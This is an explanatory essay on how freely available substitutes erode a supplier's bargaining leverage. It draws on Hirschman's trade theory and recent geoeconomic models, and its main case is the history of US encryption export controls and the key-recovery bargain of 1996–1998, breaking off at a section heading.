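# How the free spread of technology eroded supplier leverage: encryption, satellite imagery, nuclear know-how and export controls

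## Supply-side leverage and what a free substitute does to it

A government or company that controls a technology can bargain with it, by offering it to those who promise something in return or withholding it from those who refuse. The United States made such an offer to North Korea, which it suspected of working towards a nuclear weapon, in the Agreed Framework, a nuclear agreement of October 21, 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, North Korea pledged to freeze its nuclear programme, to let international inspectors eventually account for all of its nuclear material, and then to dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, a design less useful for making bombs. Both were due by 2003.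 Because North Korea would lose electricity during the freeze, the offer also included fuel oil. North Korea would receive 150,000 tons by October 1995, according to NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, and then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was complete.

Supply-side leverage is the power to influence others by granting, conditioning or refusing access to something one supplies. The reactors and the oil were an access-based inducement, an offer of access to a technology in return for a commitment by the recipient. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals of the same form, in which states that join an AI agreement would get a share of AI resources. A substitute is whatever the recipient could use without a deal. It is free if it costs nothing to obtain, even if using it costs money. For example, anyone can download an open-weight AI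 model because its developer has published the trained parameters, but running it takes computers and expertise.

Most advanced technology belongs to firms, so a government's hold over it usually rests on export controls, which forbid anyone to send listed items abroad, or to particular countries or users, without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American rules, which cover some purely civilian items as well as military ones. The European Union has had common export controls since 1994 on dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2021).

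### Hirschman on the power to interrupt

The economist Albert Hirschman explained what gives such offers their force in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which he wrote in 1941 and 1942, after escaping from Nazi-occupied Europe, and published in 1945. The book focused on how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its smaller neighbours. Hirschman argued that trade strengthens a state in two ways. It brings in goods that the state needs, including for war, which he called the supply effect. It also gives the state power over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped, which he called the influence effect. He thought this power was latent in ordinary trade between big countries and small ones, whether or not anyone had planned it. Germany had paid eastern European exporters more than world prices, and some readers took this subsidy to be the source of its influence,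 but Hirschman denied that a subsidy was necessary.

A supplier's leverage depends on how hard it is to replace. A country that could quickly buy the same goods elsewhere at the same price has little to fear from a threat to cut it off, however much it buys now. If replacing the supplier would take years and close factories in the meantime, the country will concede a good deal to avoid being cut off. A state seeking influence therefore wants customers that need the trade and can't take it elsewhere.

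Economists ignored Hirschman's 1945 book when it appeared, as Eichengreen recounts in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, and have only recently returned to it. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) tests Hirschman's claim on the network of world trade. Its results count against the popular idea that power follows the trade balance. Removing the trade imbalance between two countries from the data hardly changed the estimated balance of power between them, and across many regressions, including the trade balance raised the share of variance explained by a median of 0.001.

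Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, turned the dependence on substitutes into a formula. In their model a small country makes its output from many inputs, and a dominant state threatens to cut off the ones it controls. The country's loss, measured as the fall in the logarithm of its output, is

β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω)).

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on the threatened inputs, and β, a number between zero and one, describes how output grows with inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can replace the missing ones. If the threatened inputs take a tenth of spending, the loss is about 0.105β when σ is 2 and about 0.026β, a quarter as much, when σ is 5, even though the country's purchases are the same in both cases. If σ is 1 or less, losing any input stops production. The formula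 for withholding technology licences has the same form, scaled down by the share of spending that goes on technology.

### What an offer can buy

Clayton and colleagues define power as the difference between what the target has if the supplier is content and what it has if the supplier carries out its threat. Ask for anything that costs the target more than this difference and it will refuse. Applied to a single offer over a single period, such as a year, the ceiling is

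(value of access − cost of obtaining and using it) − (value of the best substitute − cost of obtaining and using that).

When the result is zero or less, the offer gives the supplier no leverage. A substitute need not match the original to lower the result, since a free but worse product may leave its user nearly as well off. The work of adopting a substitute can also keep the result high long after the substitute becomes available. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a buyer who switches to another computer chip may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers, even if the chips' specifications look equivalent.

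Most commitments last longer than a year, so the yearly figures have to be added up. People value a benefit next year somewhat less than the same benefit now, so the usual method is to multiply by a discount factor δ, slightly below one, for each further year. If L₁ is the ceiling in year one, L₂ in year two and so on, the ceiling for the whole offer is L₁ + δL₂ + δ²L₃ + … to the end of the term.

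An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a substitute arrives partway through an agreement. A supplier offers a country a technical service for twenty years, and in return the country promises not to build a certain facility. Keeping that promise costs the country 25 a year. The service is worth 100 a year to the country and costs it 20, with 15 going to the supplier as a fee and 5 to running the service. At first, the best substitute is worth 30 a year and costs 20. In year four, somebody publishes a better one, worth 90 a year. It is free to obtain, but the country must spend 25 a year on staff and machines to use it.

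| Invented figures, per year | Years 1–3 | Years 4–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of access | 80 | 80 |
| Net value of the best substitute | 10 | 65 |
| Most the offer can buy | 70 | 15 |
| Cost of keeping the promise | 25 | 25 |
| Gain from keeping the promise | 45 | −10 |

From year four the country loses 10 a year by keeping its promise. The supplier's service is still better than the free substitute, and the country still wants it, but no longer enough to keep the promise in return.

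The discounted sums do not show this. Valued on the day of signing at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the offer can buy a promise costing up to 354 over the twenty years, and this promise costs 327. A country that foresaw the substitute would therefore still sign, but it would gain 26 by staying to the end and 129 by leaving after year three. Because no court can enforce the promise, the country has reason to keep it only if, at every date until the term ends, the remaining years are worth more than the promise will still cost. Without the substitute, the same offer could have bought a promise costing up to 916, and the country would have had no reason to leave early.

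The supplier in the example could cut its fee from 15 to 5 in year four, which would raise the ceiling to 25, just enough to cover the promise. It would gain leverage by giving up revenue. This trade-off underlies Wagner's (1988) objection, in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, to the whole line of argument from Hirschman. A supplier on which others depend can take its advantage in money. In years one to three it could raise the fee by 25 and drop the demand for a promise, and the country would be no worse off. It therefore has reason to ask for the promise only if it values the promise at more than 25 a year, however lopsided the dependence is. A supplier that already charges as much as the customer will bear, which here means a fee of 85, has no leverage left for political demands. Wagner's argument is sound, and it means that the arithmetic can be used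 to calculate a ceiling but not to predict whether a supplier will use its leverage. A good substitute still lowers the ceiling, whether the supplier wants promises or cash.

A supplier's leverage also depends on who in the customer country gains from its help. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, points out that a government may use the help to give more to its supporters without changing its policy. If the army is blocking a concession, an offer that benefits the treasury may achieve nothing, while military aid that depends on the army's consent might work. Politics constrains the supplier too. The goods a customer needs most are often those the supplier's exporters earn the most from, and a threat to withhold them is believable only if its government can stand up to those exporters.

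### Four ways a substitute arrives

How much a substitute weakens a supplier's leverage depends a good deal on how the recipient got it. Free copying does the most damage. Once someone has published a program or a design, each further copy costs next to nothing and is as good as the first, and nobody can attach conditions to it or take it back. Encryption software spread this way in the 1990s.

Rival sellers ended the superpowers' monopoly on detailed satellite images. Customers still have to pay a rival seller, which may want promises of its own. Suppliers can prevent such competition for a while by agreeing on common restrictions, as the United States and its allies did against communist states from 1949 to 1994 through a committee called CoCom. They can also try to keep a rival weak. In a separate model of competition between two dominant states, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that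 a state has a motive to contain its rival when the two sell similar things, because a stronger rival would give every customer a better alternative.

Domestic development is slower and often expensive, and the supplier's own conduct may prompt it. Frieden notes that Nazi Germany invented polyurethane to replace rubber and methadone to replace opium. Clayton and colleagues show that firms that expect a threat move production home in advance, which removes some of the supplier's power before it has used any. Offers prompt much less of this because an offer gives the recipient another option without making it worse off if it refuses. The difference shrinks once the recipient relies on what it accepted, because the supplier can then threaten to take it away.

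Smugglers sell units of a product at a markup, and the buyer must go back for more, whereas a thief who takes designs acquires know-how, the knowledge needed to make or operate a technology. A. Q. Khan, for example, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s. But documents leave out tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that people learn only by practice, so the total cost of acquiring a technology by theft should include the cost of working out that part again.

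Of the four routes, only free copying is free diffusion in the strict sense, meaning that a technology spreads to anyone who wants it, at no charge and without anyone's permission. The other routes become free diffusion if they end in publication. A stolen design kept in one country's laboratories weakens the supplier's hold on that country alone, but publishing it weakens the supplier's hold on everyone able to use it. A rival that gives its product away has the same effect as a leak for as long as the product remains free.

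### Goods handed over and services kept up

The 1994 offer to North Korea gave its suppliers two kinds of leverage. According to KEDO, the consortium that took on the work, the offer included financing and building two reactors and supplying 500,000 metric tons of heavy fuel oil each year. A reactor is a one-time transfer. Before delivery, the supplier can withhold the reactor's entire value, but afterward it can withhold only what the reactor still needs from outside, such as fuel and spare parts. Oil is a continuing supply, so the supplier can decide whether to send each shipment.

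Suppose the supplier in the invented example provided a machine instead of a service, delivered it in year one, and had nothing further to supply. The country could then drop its promise in year two without losing anything. The substitute that appears in year four would make no difference, because the supplier would already have lost its leverage. A supplier of one-time goods therefore tries to deliver late. The Agreed Framework, for example, required North Korea to satisfy the inspectors before it received the key nuclear components of the reactors. But the longer a supplier waits, the greater the chance that a substitute appears first.

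A supplier that provides a continuing service avoids this choice as long as its product stays ahead of the alternatives. Its position is stronger still if it provides many services at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) attributes a dominant state's power to tying separate relationships together, so that a customer who breaks one agreement stands to lose several. A substitute for one service then removes only part of the penalty. The customer's gain from switching also depends on the kind of substitute. If it moves to a rival's service, the rival can cut it off in turn, whereas nobody can cut off a working copy that it runs on its own machines.

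## How published encryption software escaped US export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, which a program combines with the message using a fixed procedure called an algorithm. If the algorithm is sound, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the search. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and searching for a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work as searching for a 40-bit one.

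Until December 1996, the United States generally refused to let companies export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. In January 1997, a 40-bit key was cracked in 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At the same rate, cracking a 56-bit key would have taken 26 years, and a 128-bit key more than 10²³ years. From January 2000, anyone in the country could post an encryption program's source code on a website, whatever its key length, and only had to tell the government where it was posted.

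### Publication in the 1970s

For three decades after the Second World War, nearly all the buyers of serious encryption were governments, and the United States classed it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, trace the end of this arrangement to two developments in the 1970s. They were not neutral historians, since Diffie had helped invent one of the two developments and both he and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company.

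IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an algorithm that the US government adopted in 1977 to protect its sensitive but unclassified data. IBM's original cipher had a 128-bit key. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the company shortened it to 56 bits after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could still break.

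The other was public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, the sender and recipient used the same key and had to exchange it secretly beforehand. Diffie and Martin Hellman showed in 1976 that a person could instead have two linked keys, publish one and keep the other private. Anybody can use the published key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it, so people who have never met can write to each other securely. A year later, three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system called RSA, after their initials. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the burst of academic research that followed.

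The US government tried to stop the results of cryptographic research from getting out. It wanted the kind of power that the Department of Energy claimed over nuclear research, under which information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The NSA hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers could choose to send their papers to the agency for an opinion. The know-how was now public, and anyone with enough skill could build on it.

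### Controlling products instead

Officials still controlled what companies could ship. Exporting a munition required a separate licence for each product and customer, and approval could take weeks or months. Software companies often sold through resellers and did not know who the final customer was. Officials could also refuse a licence even when the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere, because the law on arms exports did not require them to consider foreign supply.

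No law limited the use of encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and had to design security into a product from the start, because adding it at the end worked badly. Making two versions was expensive, and a stronger domestic version would have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

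In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick export approval if they used either of two algorithms that the company kept as trade secrets. In effect, the government was offering access to foreign markets in return for weak encryption. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Diffie and Landau argue that the NSA still can't have liked the deal much, because its interception equipment had to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. While few people used encryption, an encrypted message stood out, but large numbers of weakly encrypted messages would have filled the agency's disks. Later in the decade the government offered to let companies export products with longer keys if they promised key recovery, a design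 that lets an authorised third party obtain the key.

### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It protected email and files with public-key methods and used keys far longer than US export rules allowed. Because he gave it away, he had no foreign sales to protect and nothing to gain from a deal like the one RSA Data Security made the following year.

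People uploaded PGP only to American sites, but copies soon reached users abroad, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations, according to Kehl and colleagues. A federal grand jury in San Jose heard the case, which ended without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to this outcome, which is a plausible guess. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code, the program's text as programmers write it, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government never challenged the implied claim that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, covered the book.

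In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book. The department allowed the book but classified the disk as a munition. Karn sued, arguing among other things that the algorithms were already widely available abroad. A judge dismissed his claims in 1996, calling the case a foreign policy dispute and "not one into which this Court can or will delve", in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Foreigners could therefore lawfully buy the book and type in the code, even though Karn could not mail them the disk.

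### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had written it up as an academic paper, as source code and as instructions in English, and the State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In June the department withdrew its objection to the paper, but not to the code or the instructions.

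Bernstein argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, because he had to get official permission before he could speak. American courts presume that such requirements are unconstitutional. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had meanwhile moved non-military encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Patel struck down Commerce's encryption rules as well in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

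In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the district judge's ruling against the export rules by two votes to one. The majority held that people write source code for other people to read, and can use it to express an idea or a method. A computer can't use it until a compiler has translated it into machine instructions. The rules treated posting code on a website that foreigners could reach as an export. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. Applications referred to the president had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The dissenting judge wrote that most people who use encryption source code want to protect their messages, so exporting it is conduct, much like exporting a device, even if it can also express ideas.

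In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then changed the rules, and the court sent the case back without deciding it. The Commerce Department told Bernstein in February 2000 that he could post his code. He challenged the new rules as well, but lost in 2003, when Patel held that he lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. It left open whether national security could still justify restrictions.

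No final court ruling struck down the controls. The lawsuits worked mainly by making the controls risky for the government to defend. Diffie and Landau report that the government was delighted when Bernstein's case ended as moot, because it feared losing in the Supreme Court.

### Counting the substitutes

Both sides argued over how much foreign encryption there was. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, kept a running count from 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export*, raised the foreign count to 805 products from 35 countries. They posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and searched trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new products on the web. Americans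 for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, a security software company.

The count doesn't measure use, since a product with ten customers adds as much to the total as one with a million. The increase of 149 in a year and a half is also hard to interpret, because the researchers were mainly looking for products that the earlier list had missed. They could confirm strong algorithms in at least 167 of the 805 products, or about a fifth. They counted as strong Triple DES, which applies DES three times, and four other algorithms with longer keys than DES, including one from Switzerland and one from Canada. Since a buyer needs only one good product, 167 was more than enough to show that strong encryption was available outside the United States.

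In a 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that American software still dominated world markets, and that foreign products advertising DES or another strong algorithm might be less secure than their makers claimed. This is a fair objection to the counts of foreign products. But according to the press release that Hoffman and colleagues quote, the study also found that customers could not check how strong a product was, so they sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that looked weaker. Even a weak foreign product could therefore take sales from American ones as long as buyers believed its maker's claims. Officials also argued that strong products existed abroad but few people used them, and the surveys could not refute this.

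The German company Brokat shows how the controls could create a competitor. It sold online banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in a Netscape or Microsoft browser. According to a 1998 report by a federal advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues reproduce, Brokat grew in four years from almost nothing to half of the European market for internet banking. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, but American companies had lost sales of banking software because of controls on that one component.

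*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey when American officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of these foreign products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source (Schneier on Security, *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries*, 2016). Few of the products from 1999 were still on the list. Anyone may read, change and pass on the source code of an open-source program, so it can remain in use after its original maker is gone.

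Schneier and colleagues also write that the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the worldwide availability of encryption. The survey could not have shown this, because it listed what existed in 1999, not what would have existed without the controls. American companies, then the largest suppliers of software, were selling weakened products.

### Why source code did not fit the rules

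By 1999 companies could export mass-market programs with keys of up to 56 bits after a technical review, and stronger ones to certain customers or with key recovery. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) notes that these exceptions applied only to compiled programs, which computers can run but people can't easily alter. Anyone with the source code can change the key length, or delete the part that hands over the key, and compile the program again. The government could set conditions on the export of compiled programs, but it could control source code in electronic form only by refusing to let it be exported. Hecker concluded that there was essentially no legal way to export such code except to Canada.

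Refusing an export licence works only against someone who has to apply for one. Diffie and Landau argue that the policy assumed a packaged product from an identifiable, accountable manufacturer. Such a manufacturer has foreign revenue to lose and will need more licences next year. Open-source programs came from loose groups of volunteers in many countries. Those outside the United States needed no American licence to publish their own work, and compliance was low among those inside it. The government's legal case against them was also doubtful. The government had long treated a trade-secret program as a component of a product, like an aircraft's maintenance manual, but a program anyone could download looked much more like a publication.

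When an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it, far more easily if they had the source code. Regulators tried to close this gap by controlling even programs that contained no encryption but had a place to plug it in. The rules also covered foreign products containing American encryption code, which gave programmers a reason to write their own outside the United States. Eric Young, for example, wrote SSLeay, a free library for securing web connections, in Australia, where the NSA and the Commerce Department had nothing to offer him or withhold from him. Other volunteers took over SSLeay in 1998 as OpenSSL, which much of the web came to rely on.

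### What the controls achieved

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The controls were easy to maintain for the first half of that period, because hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption or knew how to make it. This became harder in the mid-1970s, but for about another twenty years the controls still kept strong encryption out of most mass-market products.

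PGP was free from 1991, but a user had to find it, install it, learn how it worked and persuade friends to do the same, so most people went on using whatever came with their computers. In 2000 Diffie and Landau still called the encrypted share of the world's communications "minuscule". Export controls were one cause, but encryption was also hard to build into communication systems, and companies hesitated to pay for infrastructure that would be of little use until nearly everyone had it.

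The controls' success depended on whose messages the government wanted to read. An agency that sifts foreign traffic in bulk gains a great deal if most people send their messages unencrypted. The controls helped police much less in tracking careful criminals. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Congress that criminals, terrorists and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people lacked it in the mass-market products they used.

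The weak products also outlasted the policy. Kehl and colleagues describe FREAK, an attack that researchers announced in March 2015. Most engineers had stopped using the "export-grade" RSA keys of the 1990s once the controls eased, but some browsers and web servers still supported them. An attacker who got between a browser and a server could make both fall back on these keys. They had only 512 bits, which is short for an RSA key, and by 2015 an attacker could break one in hours and then steal passwords. The flaw exposed connections from Apple and Android devices to at least hundreds of thousands of websites. Researchers reported a similar attack, Logjam, in May.

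### The January 2000 rule and the present law

Open source was only one of the pressures on the government in 1999. Businesses needed encryption as online commerce grew. A National Research Council panel, thirteen of whose sixteen members held security clearances, had concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and they needed it to be secure. In the House, 258 members had sponsored a bill to loosen the export controls, though two committees had rewritten it to allow strict ones. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced on September 16 that the government would relax the controls. The other pressures would probably have changed the rules for commercial products even if nobody had published source code.

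The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on January 14. Key length largely ceased to matter. After a single government review of up to thirty days, a company could sell a "retail" product to any customer outside seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. Retail products included software that companies sold widely or gave away without tailoring it to the customer. Other products could go to private buyers, but many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. Systems for protecting large communications networks did not qualify as retail. Diffie and Landau note that national networks were the main targets of American interception. The government thus gave up control over software that anyone could copy, but kept more control over systems that customers still needed a company to build and support.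 In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would drop controls on exports among its members and close partners, and in July the United States followed with similar terms for the same countries.

Publishers of source code no longer had to wait for permission, but they had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the same agency under a later name, set the time of export as the deadline. On March 29, 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) issued a rule that ended this requirement for most published code.

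The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, as it stood in February 2025, puts publicly available encryption source code outside the export rules, even if the publisher charges a royalty on commercial products that others build from it. Anyone who publishes source code that uses "non-standard cryptography" must still email the government its web address or a copy. According to a law firm's summary, *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, the term generally means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. Encryption products that are not public still formally need a licence for every country except Canada, although exceptions cover most of them. The government still reviews the most powerful systems case by case when the buyer is a foreign government agency that it considers sensitive.

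## Export licences offered in return for key recovery, 1996–1998

Before it relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, the US government tried to use export licences to bargain with companies. From January 1997 a company could export products with 56-bit keys, instead of the usual 40, if it promised to develop products with key recovery, which would let investigators get the key. More than sixty companies submitted plans. In September 1998, three months before the offer was due to expire, the government announced it would drop the condition.

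### The Clipper chip

Key recovery grew out of the Clipper chip, an unpopular scheme the government proposed in 1993. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would hold copies of the keys and release them to police who had a court order. Manufacturers could export products containing the chip, even though its key was twice the length usually allowed for export.

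Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, lists critics' complaints about Clipper, although she advised the FBI and supported Clipper herself. The algorithm was secret, so outside experts could not check it. It ran only on special hardware, and companies could not use their own methods. The government held the keys, but users who lost theirs had no way to recover their data. The government made Clipper an official standard, but Diffie and Landau report that it attracted few users.

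In August 1995 the government offered to allow exports of software with 64-bit keys if somebody outside government held copies of the keys. Companies wanted an immediate end to limits on key length. By 1996 officials were calling the idea "key recovery" because the original term, "key escrow", had become unpopular.

### The terms of October 1996

The government had no power over encryption inside the United States. CIA director John Deutch (1996) wrote in *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, a set of memos to President Clinton and Vice President Gore, that "our principal lever is export controls." He rejected a legal ban on encryption without key recovery because he thought legislators in the United States and abroad would not pass one.

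BIS's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996) gives the terms Gore announced on October 1. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put them into force on December 30. The table compares those terms with what happened when the two-year period ended.

| Product | Terms for 1997–1998 | Plan for 1999 | Actual terms from December 31, 1998 |
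|---|---|---|---|
| 56-bit, without key recovery | Exportable if the company filed a plan and met its milestones | No exports, except further sales to existing customers | Exportable after a technical review |
| Any key length, with key recovery | Exportable after a review, if officials approved the key holder | Unchanged | Exportable after a review, with no approval of the key holder |
| Over 56 bits, without key recovery | Case by case | Unchanged | Exportable after a review to certain industries, mostly in 46 listed countries |

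To get permission to export, a company had to give the government a plan describing its research and marketing and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys. Officials granted permission for six months at a time and could refuse to renew it if the company missed a milestone. This order of events favoured the companies because they could sell 56-bit products at once and deliver recoverable ones later. They could also keep servicing the 56-bit products after 1998 and apply to sell more copies to existing customers. This reassured buyers but left the government with less to withhold at the end of the period.

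The Justice Department and the White House science office had both objected before Gore announced the offer. According to Deutch, the Justice Department believed that the government could not make companies keep their promises, and that companies had too little reason to keep them without a new law. The science office thought officials would find it hard to withdraw permission for 56-bit exports, especially if foreign companies were selling similar products. It wanted to make the permission permanent for companies that kept their commitments. Supporters of the deadline replied that the government needed it to show it was serious about key recovery.

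The deadline also threatened the companies' earnings. In November, William Reinsch (1996), who ran Commerce's export controls, warned his colleagues in *Non-Key Recovery Exports After Two Years* against a similar cut-off for products that companies could already export. The State Department was issuing about 2,500 individual licences and 500 bulk ones a year for products with keys over 40 bits, mostly for trusted customers such as banks and police forces. If these sales were to stop in 1999, he argued, foreign customers would turn to other suppliers immediately. Although Reinsch was not discussing the new 56-bit offer, his reasoning applies to it too, because a buyer has little reason to build a system around a product that may soon be unavailable.

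The government added a second inducement by moving commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies considered Commerce's licensing faster and more predictable, and Deutch called the move "an important carrot". But every company got this benefit, including those that promised nothing, so the government could gain goodwill from it but could not use it to obtain commitments. The move also changed less than companies had hoped, because the Justice Department gained a say in licensing decisions, State Department staff moved to Commerce to handle the licensing, and Clinton exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability.

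### What companies promised and built

By March 1997, twelve companies had filed key recovery plans and officials had approved six (Reinsch, 1997, *Administration Encryption Policy*). Reinsch later told Congress that the final count was more than sixty (1999, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act*). Eleven companies led by IBM had also formed a Key Recovery Alliance to develop a common approach, and it had 48 members by the end of January 1997.

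Denning reports that three companies had export licences under the new rules by the end of January. One was Trusted Information Systems, which kept the count of foreign encryption products. It could export a firewall, which controls the traffic entering a network, with either DES or the stronger Triple DES.

Other companies developed products they called "Doorbell." The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) lists ordinary routers and firewalls among this broader class of "recoverable" products. The customer's own network administrator usually managed them, and no outside party held a key. This gave the government much less than it had wanted in 1996, when it defined recovery as access without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Police who needed an administrator's help could investigate an employee secretly, but they could hardly investigate the company without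 its knowledge.

A company could join the alliance without intending to deliver recoverable products. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, was a member, but in September 1997 he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's lives. He later told Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, that some members had wanted to help and others had simply not wanted to refuse. Submitting a plan was an easy way to avoid refusing. Reinsch's testimony gives the number of plans but not the number of recoverable products sold.

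The licensing statistics do not fill this gap. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, companies made 1,753 applications for encryption licences in fiscal 1998, which ended that September. Officials approved 1,575, worth about $2 billion, denied 13, worth about $2 million, and returned the other 165, worth about $378 million, without a decision. Companies seldom apply for licences that they expect officials to refuse, so the 90 per cent approval rate does not show that officials were generous. The figures also leave out most exports made under the bargain, because a company with an approved plan could export its 56-bit products under a licence exception without applying each time. In fiscal 1999, when the government dropped the condition, companies made 1,749 applications, four fewer than the year before.

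### How 56-bit exports lost their value

Only the US government could give an American company permission to export, but the value of that permission depended on what foreign customers would pay for 56-bit products. Those customers could use free alternatives such as PGP or buy any of the hundreds of others that foreign companies sold.

Customers could also keep their American software and still get strong encryption. Denning describes SafePassage, a foreign-made program that worked alongside the 40-bit export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers. It sat between the browser and the website and encrypted the connection with a 128-bit key. Jarvis and Martin cite a federal advisory committee's 1998 finding that many American companies were arranging for foreign partners to add encryption to American programs. These companies did not have to promise the government anything to reach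 customers who wanted strong encryption.

Customers had also come to want 128-bit keys. In 1996 seven cryptographers recommended at least 75 to 90 bits for protection against a well-funded attacker, so 128 was more than most people needed. But Diffie and Landau point out that very strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weaker encryption, and customers saw no reason to settle for less. Netscape was already selling 128-bit encryption inside the United States. Companies could export 128-bit products if they included key recovery, but this demand would have helped the government only if customers had objected less to key recovery than to shorter keys.

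Then people began breaking DES, the 56-bit standard, in public. RSA Data Security offered $10,000 to whoever first found the key to a message encrypted with DES. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet won two such contests, in 1997 and early 1998. The second took 39 days and tens of thousands of computers, so officials could still argue that breaking DES was impractical.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had sponsored Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine to disprove this. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) puts the cost at well under $250,000. On July 15, 1998, the machine found a DES key in 56 hours. At the 88 billion keys a second EFF reported, it had searched about a quarter of the possible keys. A full search would have taken nine and a half days, and an average one a little under five. The NSA had estimated that a $30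 million supercomputer would need a year and three months. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers' computers found another key in less than 23 hours (EFF 1999).

Cryptographers learned little from the crack. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) notes that they had been calling 56 bits too short for years, and that the real news was how long the government had denied that such machines were possible. The crack did make 56-bit products harder to sell, because any customer could now read that a small nonprofit had broken the encryption in under three days. It also made the key recovery condition easier for the government to give up. If a nonprofit could break 56-bit encryption, a large intelligence agency presumably could too, so the government would lose less by allowing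 unrestricted exports.

### The retreat

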